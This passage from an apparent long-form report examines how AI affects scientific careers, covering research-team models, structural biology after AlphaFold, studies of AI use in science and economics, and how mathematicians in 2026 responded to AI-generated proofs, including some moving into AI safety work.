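If demand doubles, the field has 52 more juniors than it needs but is short 12 leaders. Automation has freed a net 40 people, but none of them are elite researchers. A leader might still go to an AI company, but her departure would hurt her old field more than before. This result assumes that AI cannot do the leaders' work and that juniors cannot quickly take it over.

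Demand for science also differs from demand in a shop, because governments mostly pay for researchers and projects rather than buying individual results. If a field's budget stays the same and all goes to salaries, nobody has to leave and output rises 3.3-fold. People leave if funders decide that the old amount of science was enough, or if they move money from salaries to computing.

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models what happens inside a laboratory. The leader supplies judgement, while the other members and AI carry out the work. Cheaper work lets the leader take on more of it, but AI also does a larger share. In Fourie's benchmark case, AI costs a tenth as much as a person. If it does a share *s* of the tasks, each unit of work costs *c* = 1 − 0.9*s* of its original price. The amount of work the laboratory takes on is then (1/*c*)^2.5 times the original amount, and people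 do the share 1 − *s* of it. These formulas give the following values, relative to a laboratory without AI:

| Share of tasks done by AI | Amount of work | Human team members | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 12 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 93% | 93 | 6.5 | 15 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 | 28 |

Teams grow until AI does about 93% of the work and then shrink quickly. The growth is probably far too large, since few universities would give a laboratory 4.4 times its old budget because AI had made it more efficient. But a field can hire for years while AI takes over more of its work, and then suddenly need far fewer people, so growing teams don't show that researchers' jobs are safe.

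Fourie predicts that teams in the most easily automated fields, such as algebra and theoretical computer science, will be largest around 2028. This date depends on many assumptions, and team size peaks in only half of the simulations where researchers end up using AI for 80% to 100% of the tasks it could do. Fourie also followed 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints and found no detectable effect of AI on team size up to the end of 2025. This matches the model's prediction for a period when few researchers used AI agents. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026, only 20% regularly used agents that write code.

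### Structural biologists after AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Starting in 1994, computational biologists held a contest every two years to predict shapes that experimenters had found but not yet published. Until 2016 the winners rarely scored above 40 out of 100. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, about as accurate as an experiment. In July 2021 DeepMind put predictions for 365,000 proteins online for free, and a year later it had covered more than 200 million.

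The people who had trained for years to find these shapes by experiment mostly carried on. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026), the economists Hill and Stein, who also worked on the pivot penalty study, examined 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024 in the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive. Neither the rate of deposits nor the number of papers about new structures in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* fell after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021. Over 60% of the structures near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so scientists weren't just finishing old projects.

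Experimenters also didn't move to harder proteins in large numbers. AlphaFold2 gives each prediction a confidence score, so Hill and Stein could check whether experimenters now favoured proteins that it predicts badly. The average score of the proteins they chose fell by about one point, a small change given that scores typically vary by more than ten. Hill and Stein cite a study by Qian that did find a shift away from the best-predicted proteins, but only within narrow classes of similar proteins.

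Their methods changed most. About three-quarters of the structures came from X-ray crystallography, in which scientists work out a protein's shape from the way it scatters X-rays. This is much easier if they can start from a similar shape that is already known. Before AlphaFold2, scientists used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no known close relative than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was below ten points. When scientists used the shortcut for proteins with no known close relative and reported their starting shape, it was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

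"Structural biologists are still doing what they were doing in many ways," Hill told Kellogg Insight in *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026). One explanation is that the predictions aren't good enough to replace experiments. Other researchers compared predictions with about 100 experimental structures and estimated that AlphaFold2 had misplaced about 10% of the building blocks it had positioned with very high confidence. AlphaFold2 also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a drug designer may need the shape it takes when a particular drug is attached. In Kremer's terms, a wrong shape could spoil everything that follows, so the experiment is still worth doing.

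A less flattering explanation is that people with rare skills, and often with tenure, keep using them even when the results have become less useful. Hill and Stein think the papers in top journals are evidence against this. That evidence is weaker because the reviewers of those papers are often structural biologists themselves.

Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold2 led experimenters to explore less familiar proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, counted a structure as novel if nobody had previously solved a protein with a similar sequence. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After AlphaFold2's release it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared about 530,000 proteins according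 to how much of each one AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. For proteins predicted with high confidence throughout, deposits of structures rose by 41%, and further deposits on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and the newly solved proteins tended to be close relatives of those already solved.

The results differ partly because the studies make different comparisons. Sun and colleagues compare the field with its own past, so their result could reflect something else that changed around 2021. Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones, so they would miss any change that affected both equally. But they also found fewer structures from entirely new families of proteins, which is hard to reconcile with the more optimistic result.

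Counts of structures in the archive can't show whether individual scientists changed direction. *The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) compared structural biologists with other life scientists before and after AlphaFold2. Structural biologists published as many papers as before, but their work moved away from their earlier research, and their new projects received 10% more citations. Highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to use AlphaFold2 successfully, and the citation gap between the two groups widened. AI seems to have complemented the field's leading scientists and given them a reason to stay.

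AlphaFold2 may also have helped some less privileged scientists. In *AI-qualizing Science*, Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) found that it benefited researchers at lower-ranked universities, who made gains in top journals. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yu, since a highly cited scientist can work at a university without expensive equipment.

Some estimates of AlphaFold2's effect on output are larger. Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in Science*, a commissioned study of 5 million publications, patents and structures, compared AlphaFold2 users with other scientists. Users deposited 45–49% more structures than similar non-users, according to the summary *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*. This may be because more productive scientists adopted AlphaFold2 sooner. Sun and colleagues found that papers citing AlphaFold account for about a fifth of new structures, so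 even if AlphaFold2 caused the whole difference, the field's total would have grown by only about 7%. An increase that small would be hard to see in Hill and Stein's data.

### Biologists who use the structures

Many more biologists use protein structures than produce them, and some of these users changed topic after AlphaFold2. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold2 with proteins that did. Research other than structure determination, such as studies of a protein's function or role in disease, grew by 16–25% on the proteins without a prior structure relative to those with one.

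The biochemist Andrea Pauli, for example, had found a protein on zebrafish eggs that is essential for fertilisation, but she did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold revealed the shape of a little-known protein, Tmem81. This led her team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise the egg, and experiments supported the idea. Pauli took up a new question without leaving her field or learning to determine protein structures herself.

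Before AlphaFold2, proteins with solved structures had at least nine times as many papers on average as those without, so research on the two groups might have grown at different rates even without the new predictions. But papers on previously unsolved proteins were much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that the predictions contributed to the difference.

Hill and Stein found no similar increase in early drug research, though their data leave out much of what companies do in private. Hill told Kellogg Insight that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that automating any single task would not speed it up meaningfully. He hopes people will turn to the remaining bottlenecks. If the same is true in other fields, scientists whose step is automated are more likely to move to the next step in their own field than to AI companies.

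### The scientists who predicted structures

AlphaFold2 competed most directly with the computational biologists who had been trying to predict protein structures themselves. There is much less evidence about what they did next. Hill and Stein cite a study by Cavalli of laboratories that were working on prediction when the first AlphaFold appeared in 2018. Those run by life scientists tried to compete by hiring more computer scientists. Greener (2025) describes later changes in the field. The prediction contest struggled for funding until Google gave it a reprieve, and it now assesses the many variants of AlphaFold. Companies set up research groups in the area and sometimes later laid them off.

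Over about a year, DeepMind reassigned most of the original AlphaFold paper's authors, and nearly a quarter of them left the company, according to The Next Web, which cites the Financial Times. The Decoder reports that key authors left for Anthropic. DeepMind used to organise researchers around single scientific problems, but it now also builds general systems, based on its Gemini models, that help scientists and may eventually automate parts of their work.

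Here a group of elite researchers solved its main problem, and many of them went on to work on more general AI. But they already worked for an AI company, so the move was a small change for most of them, and their employer made many of the decisions.

### Research teams and assistants

AlphaFold2 does one well-defined task. Evidence about AI in science more generally is harder to interpret, because researchers use AI for many things and often don't say so. A widely quoted 2024 result on AI in materials discovery no longer counts as evidence. MIT disowned the paper, written by one of its doctoral students, in 2025 and said it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

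*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu, Evans and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study, covering 41 million papers, and appeared in *Nature*. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI from their titles and abstracts. The model identified 310,957 such papers across six natural sciences. Human experts checked a sample and mostly agreed with the model's classifications.

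Teams that used AI had 1.33 fewer members on average, a difference of 19%. Most of the difference was in juniors, whom the study defines as scientists who have not yet led a project. AI teams averaged 1.99 juniors and 3.58 established scientists, compared with 2.89 and 4.01 in other teams. This resembles the invented field above, where automation mainly reduces the need for juniors. But the difference doesn't prove that AI replaced anyone, because a project that applies AI to existing data may always have needed fewer people than one that collects its own samples.

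AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total, and most of them use older methods, such as programs that classify images, so they are weak evidence about agents that can write code or carry out a whole analysis. Bianchini and Coroama studied the period after ChatGPT and found that the fall in people per task was especially clear in conceptualisation, execution and writing. Conceptualisation isn't routine, so scientists may also be discussing ideas with AI that they once discussed with each other. By contrast, Fourie cites work by Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse in which grant proposals that involved AI had larger teams.

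Author lists leave out many of the people who do routine work. In economics, research assistants clean data, write code and search the literature, and authors usually thank them in the acknowledgements. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, collected 56,585 working papers from 24 series and compared papers that disclosed AI use with papers by the same economist that did not. The main comparison covers 7,243 papers published since 2023, 468 of which disclosed AI use.

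Papers that disclosed AI use named 0.55 more assistants in their acknowledgments than other papers, which named 0.83 on average. The whole difference came from papers that used AI for tasks such as coding and data work, not from those that used it only for writing. The AI papers were also about a tenth longer, mostly because of their appendices. This fits the idea that when AI makes analysis easier, economists do more of it and then need people to help with the larger project.

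Other explanations are possible. Disclosure is voluntary, and an economist who is careful to report her use of AI may also be more careful to thank everyone. Or she may use AI mainly on her largest projects, which would have needed more assistants anyway. An acknowledgement also doesn't show how many hours an assistant worked or what he did.

But the overall trend doesn't suggest that assistants are disappearing. In the series run by universities, central banks and similar institutions, the share of papers that thanked any assistant stayed between 27% and 32% from 2022 to 2026, while the share that disclosed AI use rose from zero to about one in six. Fourie cites a study by Jiang and Wang that found AI narrowed the gap in output between economists with and without assistants. Economists who can't afford an assistant may use AI instead, while those who have one use both.

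### Which topics AI users choose

Hao and colleagues also measured how widely AI papers are spread across topics. They used a language model to place papers on a map, with similar papers close together, and then compared the area covered by equal-sized samples of AI papers and other papers. The AI papers covered 4.63% less area. They also covered less in each of the six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 smaller fields.

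The amount of available data explained where scientists used AI, but a topic's popularity and funding hardly did. This gives a simple reason for the crowding, since AI needs data and researchers who use it choose topics that already have plenty. Scientists who follow up AI papers also engage with each other's work 22% less.

The difference in coverage is small, and part of it may come from vocabulary. Two papers on unrelated diseases might look similar because both describe a neural network. The study also compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, so it can't show whether the same scientists would have explored more widely without AI.

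AlphaFold2 seems to have had the opposite effect, leading biologists who use protein structures to explore less familiar topics. Sun and colleagues explain this with a model in which a researcher picks one project from many. If an AI tool improves her chances most where scientists already know a lot, she gives up more by working on an obscure topic, so she moves towards familiar ones. If it helps most where they know little, she has a reason to explore. AlphaFold2 gave biologists usable structures for proteins that had none, whereas many other tools work best where scientists have already collected data.

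So there is no general answer to whether AI makes scientists more adventurous. In both cases, though, researchers mostly changed topic within their own science. None of these studies follows people who left research or joined an AI company, because those people would stop appearing in the data.

### The loss of apprenticeship

Junior scientists who run simulations for senior colleagues learn what normal results look like. Without that experience, they may not notice when a result is strange enough to deserve a second look. DeBardeleben describes this experience as an important part of scientific training and warns that laboratories will have to replace it deliberately if agents take over the routine work. Otherwise, automation could make research judgement more valuable while reducing the number of people who acquire it.

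The market may not solve this problem. Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo argued in 2025 that novices get their training in exchange for doing routine work at low pay. If AI does that work for less, an expert has less reason to take on a novice, even if the field will need that novice later. Each laboratory can hope that others will train the next generation.

Juniors could also find it harder to show how good they are. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models the market for research assistants who hope to enter a doctoral programme. They accept low pay partly because a professor who has watched them work can write a convincing recommendation. If AI lets a weak assistant hand in polished code and a tidy literature review, the professor learns less about the assistant's ability from the results. If it makes every applicant look better while the number of places stays the same, applicants'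 chances don't improve on average. Wang suggests that professors watch how assistants reach their results and test some of them in person. The paper's argument is theoretical, and it doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

Some early signs suggest that young people are losing opportunities. DeBardeleben cites American payroll data that show a widening employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because employers have hired fewer of them. The gap is widest where people mostly use AI to automate work. The researchers behind the data don't claim that AI caused the gap, and few of these workers are scientists. In scientific research, Yu found that protein structure papers had lead authors with more years of experience on average after AlphaFold2 appeared. Junior researchers may have had fewer chances to lead, but experienced scientists may also have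 become more productive.

One reply is that laboratories can deliberately keep people in practice. Pilots and nuclear operators still do some tasks by hand to keep skills they might need in an emergency, and DeBardeleben mentions a proposal to build similar "manual gates" into other automated work. A laboratory could require every new member to analyse a few data sets without AI. This would slow the laboratory down, so one under pressure to publish might drop the requirement unless a funder paid for it.

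Juniors might learn judgement by exercising it earlier. In Hao and colleagues' data, juniors who used AI were less likely to leave academia and took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't. But the juniors who adopted AI may have been more ambitious to begin with, and someone who leads a project sooner doesn't necessarily lead it well. The number of economics papers that thank assistants has stayed steady, which is also reassuring, although assistants who spend their days checking an agent's code may learn less than those who write their own.

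How much the loss matters for AI progress depends on whether AI can supply research judgement by the mid-2030s. If it takes eight or nine years to go from newcomer to project leader, that is when juniors whom nobody hires in 2026 would have led their first projects. Their absence may hardly matter if AI can supply that judgement by then. Otherwise, the experts who trained before automation will become harder to replace as they retire, and losing one to another field will do more harm.

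## 2026: mathematicians respond to automated proof

Within about six months, AI took over proving theorems, the work that decides who gets jobs and prizes in mathematics. AlphaFold2 had taken over only one step of structural biologists' work, and most of them continued their work.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. The counterexample fitted in a tweet. Howlett writes in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that a few months earlier, a result like this could have won a young mathematician a tenure-track job. OpenAI announced ten more advances in August. On 8 September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. The problem is one of the seven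 Millennium Prize Problems, and nobody had solved one for 20 years. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October.

In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on how mathematicians are reacting to AI. The proof took about six weeks. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had gone unproven since 1859. A month earlier, Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would settle it together around 2050.

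The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Computers checked all of it before any human understood the argument, and mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere then started writing a version that people could follow. Tao had raised the possibility of such a proof four months earlier. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, in July he told the International Congress of Mathematicians, the field's largest meeting, that a major result might soon have a verified proof that nobody could explain.

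### What young mathematicians expect to do

Most of the mathematicians who spoke publicly about these results had secure jobs, so three doctoral students at MIT surveyed mathematicians without job security. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs.

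The three students first wrote a questionnaire for their own department. For the larger survey, they asked colleagues at other universities to forward an online form to their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth and group chats. The form was open from 17 September to 8 October, so nearly everyone answered after the Navier–Stokes announcement but before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts.

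Two press accounts, Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, give the main splits:

| Question | Gloomier answer | Brighter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% lower | 10% higher |
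| Using AI for research (users only) | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check rather than rigorous research, and they warn that their own views may have influenced the questions and whom they contacted. Mathematicians who were upset about AI may also have been more likely to reply. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about young mathematicians in general, but the mood among those who replied is clear, with gloomier answers outnumbering brighter ones by more than seven to one on the first three questions.

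The 70% in the first row counts a student whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% the same as one whose chance fell from 60% to 10%, so it doesn't show that 70% of young mathematicians will leave. Radar Digital also reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to. It is unclear whether the 8% refers to all respondents or only to those who had considered a change, but either way it is about 20 people.

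The question about staying in mathematics also didn't mention AI, although it followed one that did. It asked how the chance of staying had changed over the last couple of months, and American researchers had other reasons to worry about their careers. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists shortly after major changes to American science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from what they recalled feeling six months earlier. A sudden loss of confidence can therefore happen without automation. In mathematics, though, the question about motivation asked specifically about the effect of AI, and the answers were even gloomier.

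The survey didn't ask where people would go, which is its largest gap for forecasting, and the published comments offer only hints. One person was considering moving into AI safety if they became worried enough about human extinction and believed they could make a difference. Another planned to continue with mathematics until forced out, and a third wondered about studying something more applied. Several more thought the danger to humanity mattered far more than the future of mathematics, but didn't say they would work on reducing it.

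### Why explaining AI's proofs appeals to so few

*A New Consciousness of Mathematics* explains that Tao divides work on a proof into generation, verification and digestion. Digestion means helping the community understand a correct proof through talks, survey articles, textbooks and conversation. Some senior mathematicians have suggested a new role for their younger colleagues, who could concentrate on digestion if AI generates proofs and Lean verifies them.

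More than half of the survey's respondents said they would no longer want a career in mathematics if digestion became their main creative task, according to DeepTech.

When the same people chose their favourite parts of mathematics, they put understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty ahead of solving problems, so a job devoted to understanding ought to suit them. One respondent's comment helps to explain why it doesn't. This person compared reading an AI's proof to crossing a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is solid, but the walker has never touched the rocks in the valley and doesn't know why the bridge had to be there. On this view, mathematicians come to understand a subject mainly by trying to prove things and failing, so a machine that supplies the proof also removes the usual way of learning what it means.

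Others doubted that anyone would pay for digestion on a large scale, and one suspected the idea came mostly from people with tenure. Another said a university administrator would compare $40,000 a year for a postdoc with $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor. AI may also learn to explain proofs well.

Some evidence supports the doubt about money. In October the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a $15 million programme for workshops, checking AI-assisted results and developing standards. The programme does little for someone who wants a permanent post. A mathematician commenting on Tao's blog calculated that the money would pay for a few dozen two-year postdocs, and complained that it would mostly help AI companies get their output checked.

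### Changing problems without changing jobs

Some young mathematicians have also responded to AI by choosing different problems. One respondent gave up on at least two projects because AI might solve a well-known conjecture after they had spent two months on it. Another could think of nothing safe to work on except problems that nobody had written down. A third spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and an AI immediately found a much shorter one. This respondent now concentrates on concepts and no longer works on such proofs.

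Many Americans also changed topics after the Soviet mathematicians arrived, but they could move to other fields, whereas these students are looking for individual questions that no AI user has thought to ask.

Mathematicians have become less open about the questions they are working on, because someone else could use AI to answer them first. One research group, which had agreed to work on a set of problems with little help from AI, showed its unfinished work to a visiting student, who later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of them. Other respondents no longer list open questions at the end of their papers or post early drafts on social media. Mathematicians have traditionally shared unfinished ideas freely. If many of them stop, everyone will find it harder to learn what others are working on, including those who stay in the field and want to collaborate.

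Some commenters also clearly find that AI complements their work. One spends less time on the details of arguments and more on how the pieces fit together and which problems to pose, which is the shift from routine technical work to research judgement that optimists expect. But the same person thinks AI may overtake humans at those tasks too within a year or two, and is more pessimistic than before despite getting more done. Someone who expects an advantage to last so briefly has little reason to build a career on it.

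### The mathematicians who moved

The best-documented move is Jacob Tsimerman's to OpenAI's safety team, which he announced on 23 July. The Canadian news site BetaKit reported that he was leaving the University of Toronto, but *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, a Wall Street Journal profile (Cohen, 2026), reported that he took leave rather than resigning. In September a Canadian magazine still called him a Toronto professor.

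Tsimerman wants to use mathematical methods to measure AI's progress, understand its decisions and make sure it doesn't lead to human extinction. A neural network stores what it has learned as an enormous collection of numbers, and nobody yet knows how to tell from them how the system represents the world or chooses what to do. Tsimerman thinks the field still lacks the right ideas for a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are used to working without the right ideas. In November, Tsimerman (2026) argued to a general audience in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* that mathematics can supply a precise and rigorous theory of a technology.

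"I'm trying to direct people into AI safety as much as I can," he told Understanding AI the day after his announcement. In September he announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in the San Francisco Bay Area and would be its scientific director. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that the institute has no ties to any company or university, but does not make clear how this role fits with his job at OpenAI. In July he had said that the best place to work on safety was inside an AI laboratory.

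The institute will start its first full research semester in January 2027. It plans to teach mathematicians the existing theories quickly, through seminars and working groups, and to publish ideas as lecture notes or blog posts when journals would take too long. If this works, newcomers will lose less by switching fields, because they will have teachers and colleagues from the start. Tsimerman says that he and his colleagues would be thrilled if somebody else made superintelligence safe before they opened. Their lack of concern for credit may appeal to mathematicians who have just seen AI ruin the race to prove results first.

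The institute could therefore contribute far more to safety research than Tsimerman's own work if it brings in 20 able mathematicians who would not otherwise have come. But the survey contains only one clear sign that mathematicians are interested in moving to the field.

Alpöge is also a number theorist at an AI company, but he has used his position to do mathematics. With Claude, he posted the Jacobian counterexample in July and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. This work is hard to classify, but in its effect on AI progress it is closer to capabilities research than to safety. Although a theorem about prime numbers doesn't itself make AI more capable, Howlett writes that AI companies see success in mathematics as a way to persuade investors that they are on the path to superintelligence. A mathematician who pushes a model to its limits also shows its developers where those limits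 are.

Ken Ono, who works at Axiom Math, has had a hard time recommending his path to others. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he told about 150 mathematicians and students at Berkeley that the students might graduate into a profession that no longer existed. The audience was angry and frustrated and kept interrupting him with questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

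Ono and Tsimerman both decided to move before the Navier–Stokes result. Each acted on a forecast rather than waiting for AI to take his job, and each had a professorship to return to if the forecast was wrong, a fallback that few graduate students have.

These cases can't show how mathematicians in general are dividing between safety and capabilities, because reporters write about a Fields medallist who joins OpenAI but rarely about a postdoc who takes an ordinary engineering job there. A complete record does exist for the four new medallists, who were all asked after the July ceremony what they would do next. Only Tsimerman was changing employer. Of the others, one planned to continue with differential equations, one wanted to experiment with AI and one had no idea.

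Some leading mathematicians now spend time on AI without changing jobs, so a count of job changes would miss their work. In September nine of them, including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). OpenAI had asked some of them to set up an advisory board, but they created an independent group instead. Their first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release its large collection of new results. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements. Like the physicists who advised governments on nuclear weapons, they have access but no power to decide.

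### The mathematicians who stay

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the 25 Fields medallists published their declaration. They argued that AI companies are pursuing the wrong goal. The companies want to solve famous problems to show what their models can do, while mathematicians also want to understand why the answers are true. The medallists feared that mass-produced proofs would damage the community that creates this understanding. More than 7,200 mathematicians signed within days.

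Tao's signature was notable because he had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* reports that he now thinks companies are racing to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society. He has responded by campaigning and rethinking what his profession is for.

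In his July lecture Tao argued that mathematics has several goals, such as solving problems, understanding the world and building a community. Mathematicians rarely had to choose between them, because anyone who solved a hard problem usually advanced the others too. AI can advance one goal at the expense of the rest, so mathematicians now have to say which ones they care about. They may struggle to agree. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) points out that they have no consensus even on whether their value to society lies in discovering new mathematics or in helping people understand it.

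Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), two members of MIT's mathematics department, give the most detailed plan in *Mathematics of the Future*. They want their colleagues to abandon what they call an "ownership culture", in which a mathematician's standing depends on who proved what first. They propose that people explore the much larger area of mathematics that AI makes accessible, interpret AI's results, and repair and formalise the existing literature. Because a paper no longer shows its author's ability, they want departments to judge candidates more by talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring.

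They argue that mathematicians will stay employed partly because universities change slowly, students will still want human teachers, and some mathematics posts depend on endowments that a university can't spend on anything else. They also name AI safety as a promising source of work for mathematicians. These arguments are more convincing for people who already have posts than for those looking for one, because a university can stop hiring while keeping all its current professors.

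Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry reached similar conclusions at a Harvard meeting in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities reward more kinds of work and that funders put students and early-career mathematicians first. It also calls for lasting partnerships with AI companies, partly to help with AI safety. Departments could adopt some of the hiring advice immediately, although the participants admit that it may temporarily give faculty more work.

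Some senior mathematicians don't see a crisis. The Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau called the Riemann proof a good omen. He expects mathematics to become more like physics or chemistry, with machines supplying answers and people working out the reasons, and he thinks human taste in choosing questions will be the hardest thing to replace. Yau is starting a journal for AI-assisted mathematics. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said he expects to be doing his best work in five years, thanks to AI tools. He imagines a library containing a proof of every theorem, with guides to explain them, and thinks mathematicians who found it would get to work at once.

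Others want to refuse the technology. *Mathematicians need to act* argues that using a technology is always a choice, and calls on mathematicians to organise, press for regulation and put social pressure on those who break ranks. Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip* describes students and senior colleagues at a conference in Utah who, in effect, wanted to know how to join the resistance. In September a group of prominent mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which was already being planned before the Navier–Stokes result.

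The mathematicians who refuse to use AI want to act together because a student who refuses alone may lose a job to one who uses it. Each student therefore has a reason to give in, even if most would rather not use AI. A tenured professor can refuse at much less risk. One survey respondent would prefer never to use AI but feels pressure to keep up with colleagues who do, and would happily follow a rule that limited everybody. Another avoids AI in order to learn to solve problems, and has seen fellow students who use it publish more.

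Many of those who stay are worried about more than mathematics. In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president asking him to declare an AI emergency. They expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI and what it could mean for civilisation. Another 500 mathematicians endorsed the letter. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* that about 300 people then attended a meeting on mathematics and AI at the society's London headquarters, and 700 joined online.

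Most of the American scientists who campaigned on nuclear weapons after 1945 also kept their ordinary jobs, but they had few alternatives. Mathematicians in 2026 have more, so a lack of places to go can't fully explain why so few are known to have moved into safety research. Some may not know how they could help, and others may think a letter is enough or that they would be of little use in a new field. Also, less than three months passed between the Navier–Stokes announcement and the end of November, and few academics can change jobs that quickly.

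### Whether the work was routine

The proofs that upset mathematicians in 2026 could be checked, as routine technical work can. But nobody knew in advance how to produce the greatest of them, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of very able people had tried and failed to find.

Some of the earlier results are closer to routine work. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* argues that none of them required an extensive new theory. The counterexample to the unit distance conjecture used ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics. An expert in that subject would probably have found a counterexample if they had looked, but such experts had no particular reason to look. AI had the advantage of knowing both subjects. This is a fair account of the unit distance problem, but it was written before September, and neglect can't explain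 why the Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems had stayed open.

Mathematicians have traditionally responded to automation by changing what they count as routine. Jordan Ellenberg wrote in 2014 that if machines took over much of what mathematicians called research, mathematicians would reclassify that work as "computation" and move on. Yu Deng, who won the Fields Medal alongside Tsimerman, similarly expects that people will supply new theories and frameworks, AI will fill in the technical details, and mathematicians will keep redefining which details are technical.

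This worked for calculators and computer algebra because there was always harder work that machines couldn't do. Tsimerman doubts that will remain true. He told Understanding AI that people had first said AI would speak but never do mathematics, and then that it would win contests but never do research. Some of his colleagues now say it will never build theories. Greg Burnham, who studies AI's abilities at the research group Epoch AI, thought in the summer that the evidence fitted either outcome. AI has since proved harder theorems, but proving a hard theorem is different from building a fruitful new theory, which is much more difficult to test.

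In everyday research, AI still does mostly routine work. Among survey respondents who described how they used it, 85% searched the literature with it, 68% looked for errors and 54% proved specific results, while only 13% had asked it for complete proofs. Several of the most famous AI results came from models that OpenAI had not released, so most mathematicians would underestimate how far automation has gone if they judged only by their own use.

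The case suggests that AI's progress depends more on whether a result can be checked than on whether the work is routine. Lean can check a proof of any difficulty, so a company can train a model by trial and error without a human marking the answers. No program can check whether a question is worth asking or an explanation gives insight. If this is right, AI may take over some brilliant work, such as finding better algorithms, before it can reliably do dull work whose results are hard to check, such as deciding which entries in a messy data set are mistakes.

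Automated proof changes who is available to move. When AI does only routine work, it mainly frees junior researchers. In mathematics, it has also reduced leading researchers' advantage in their own specialities, so they have less reason to stay for the research itself. But universities also employ mathematicians to teach, so the leaders keep their salaries and junior mathematicians still have the least job security.

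Automated proof also changes what an AI company gets when it hires a great mathematician. Tsimerman became famous for proving hard theorems, and he expects AI to surpass him at it within two years. He can contribute for longer through his sense of which ideas might lead somewhere, but he will be applying it to a subject in which he has spent much less time. Prizes for theorems are only indirect evidence of how good his judgment will be there.

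## Late 2026: how talent divides between AI capabilities, safety and other work

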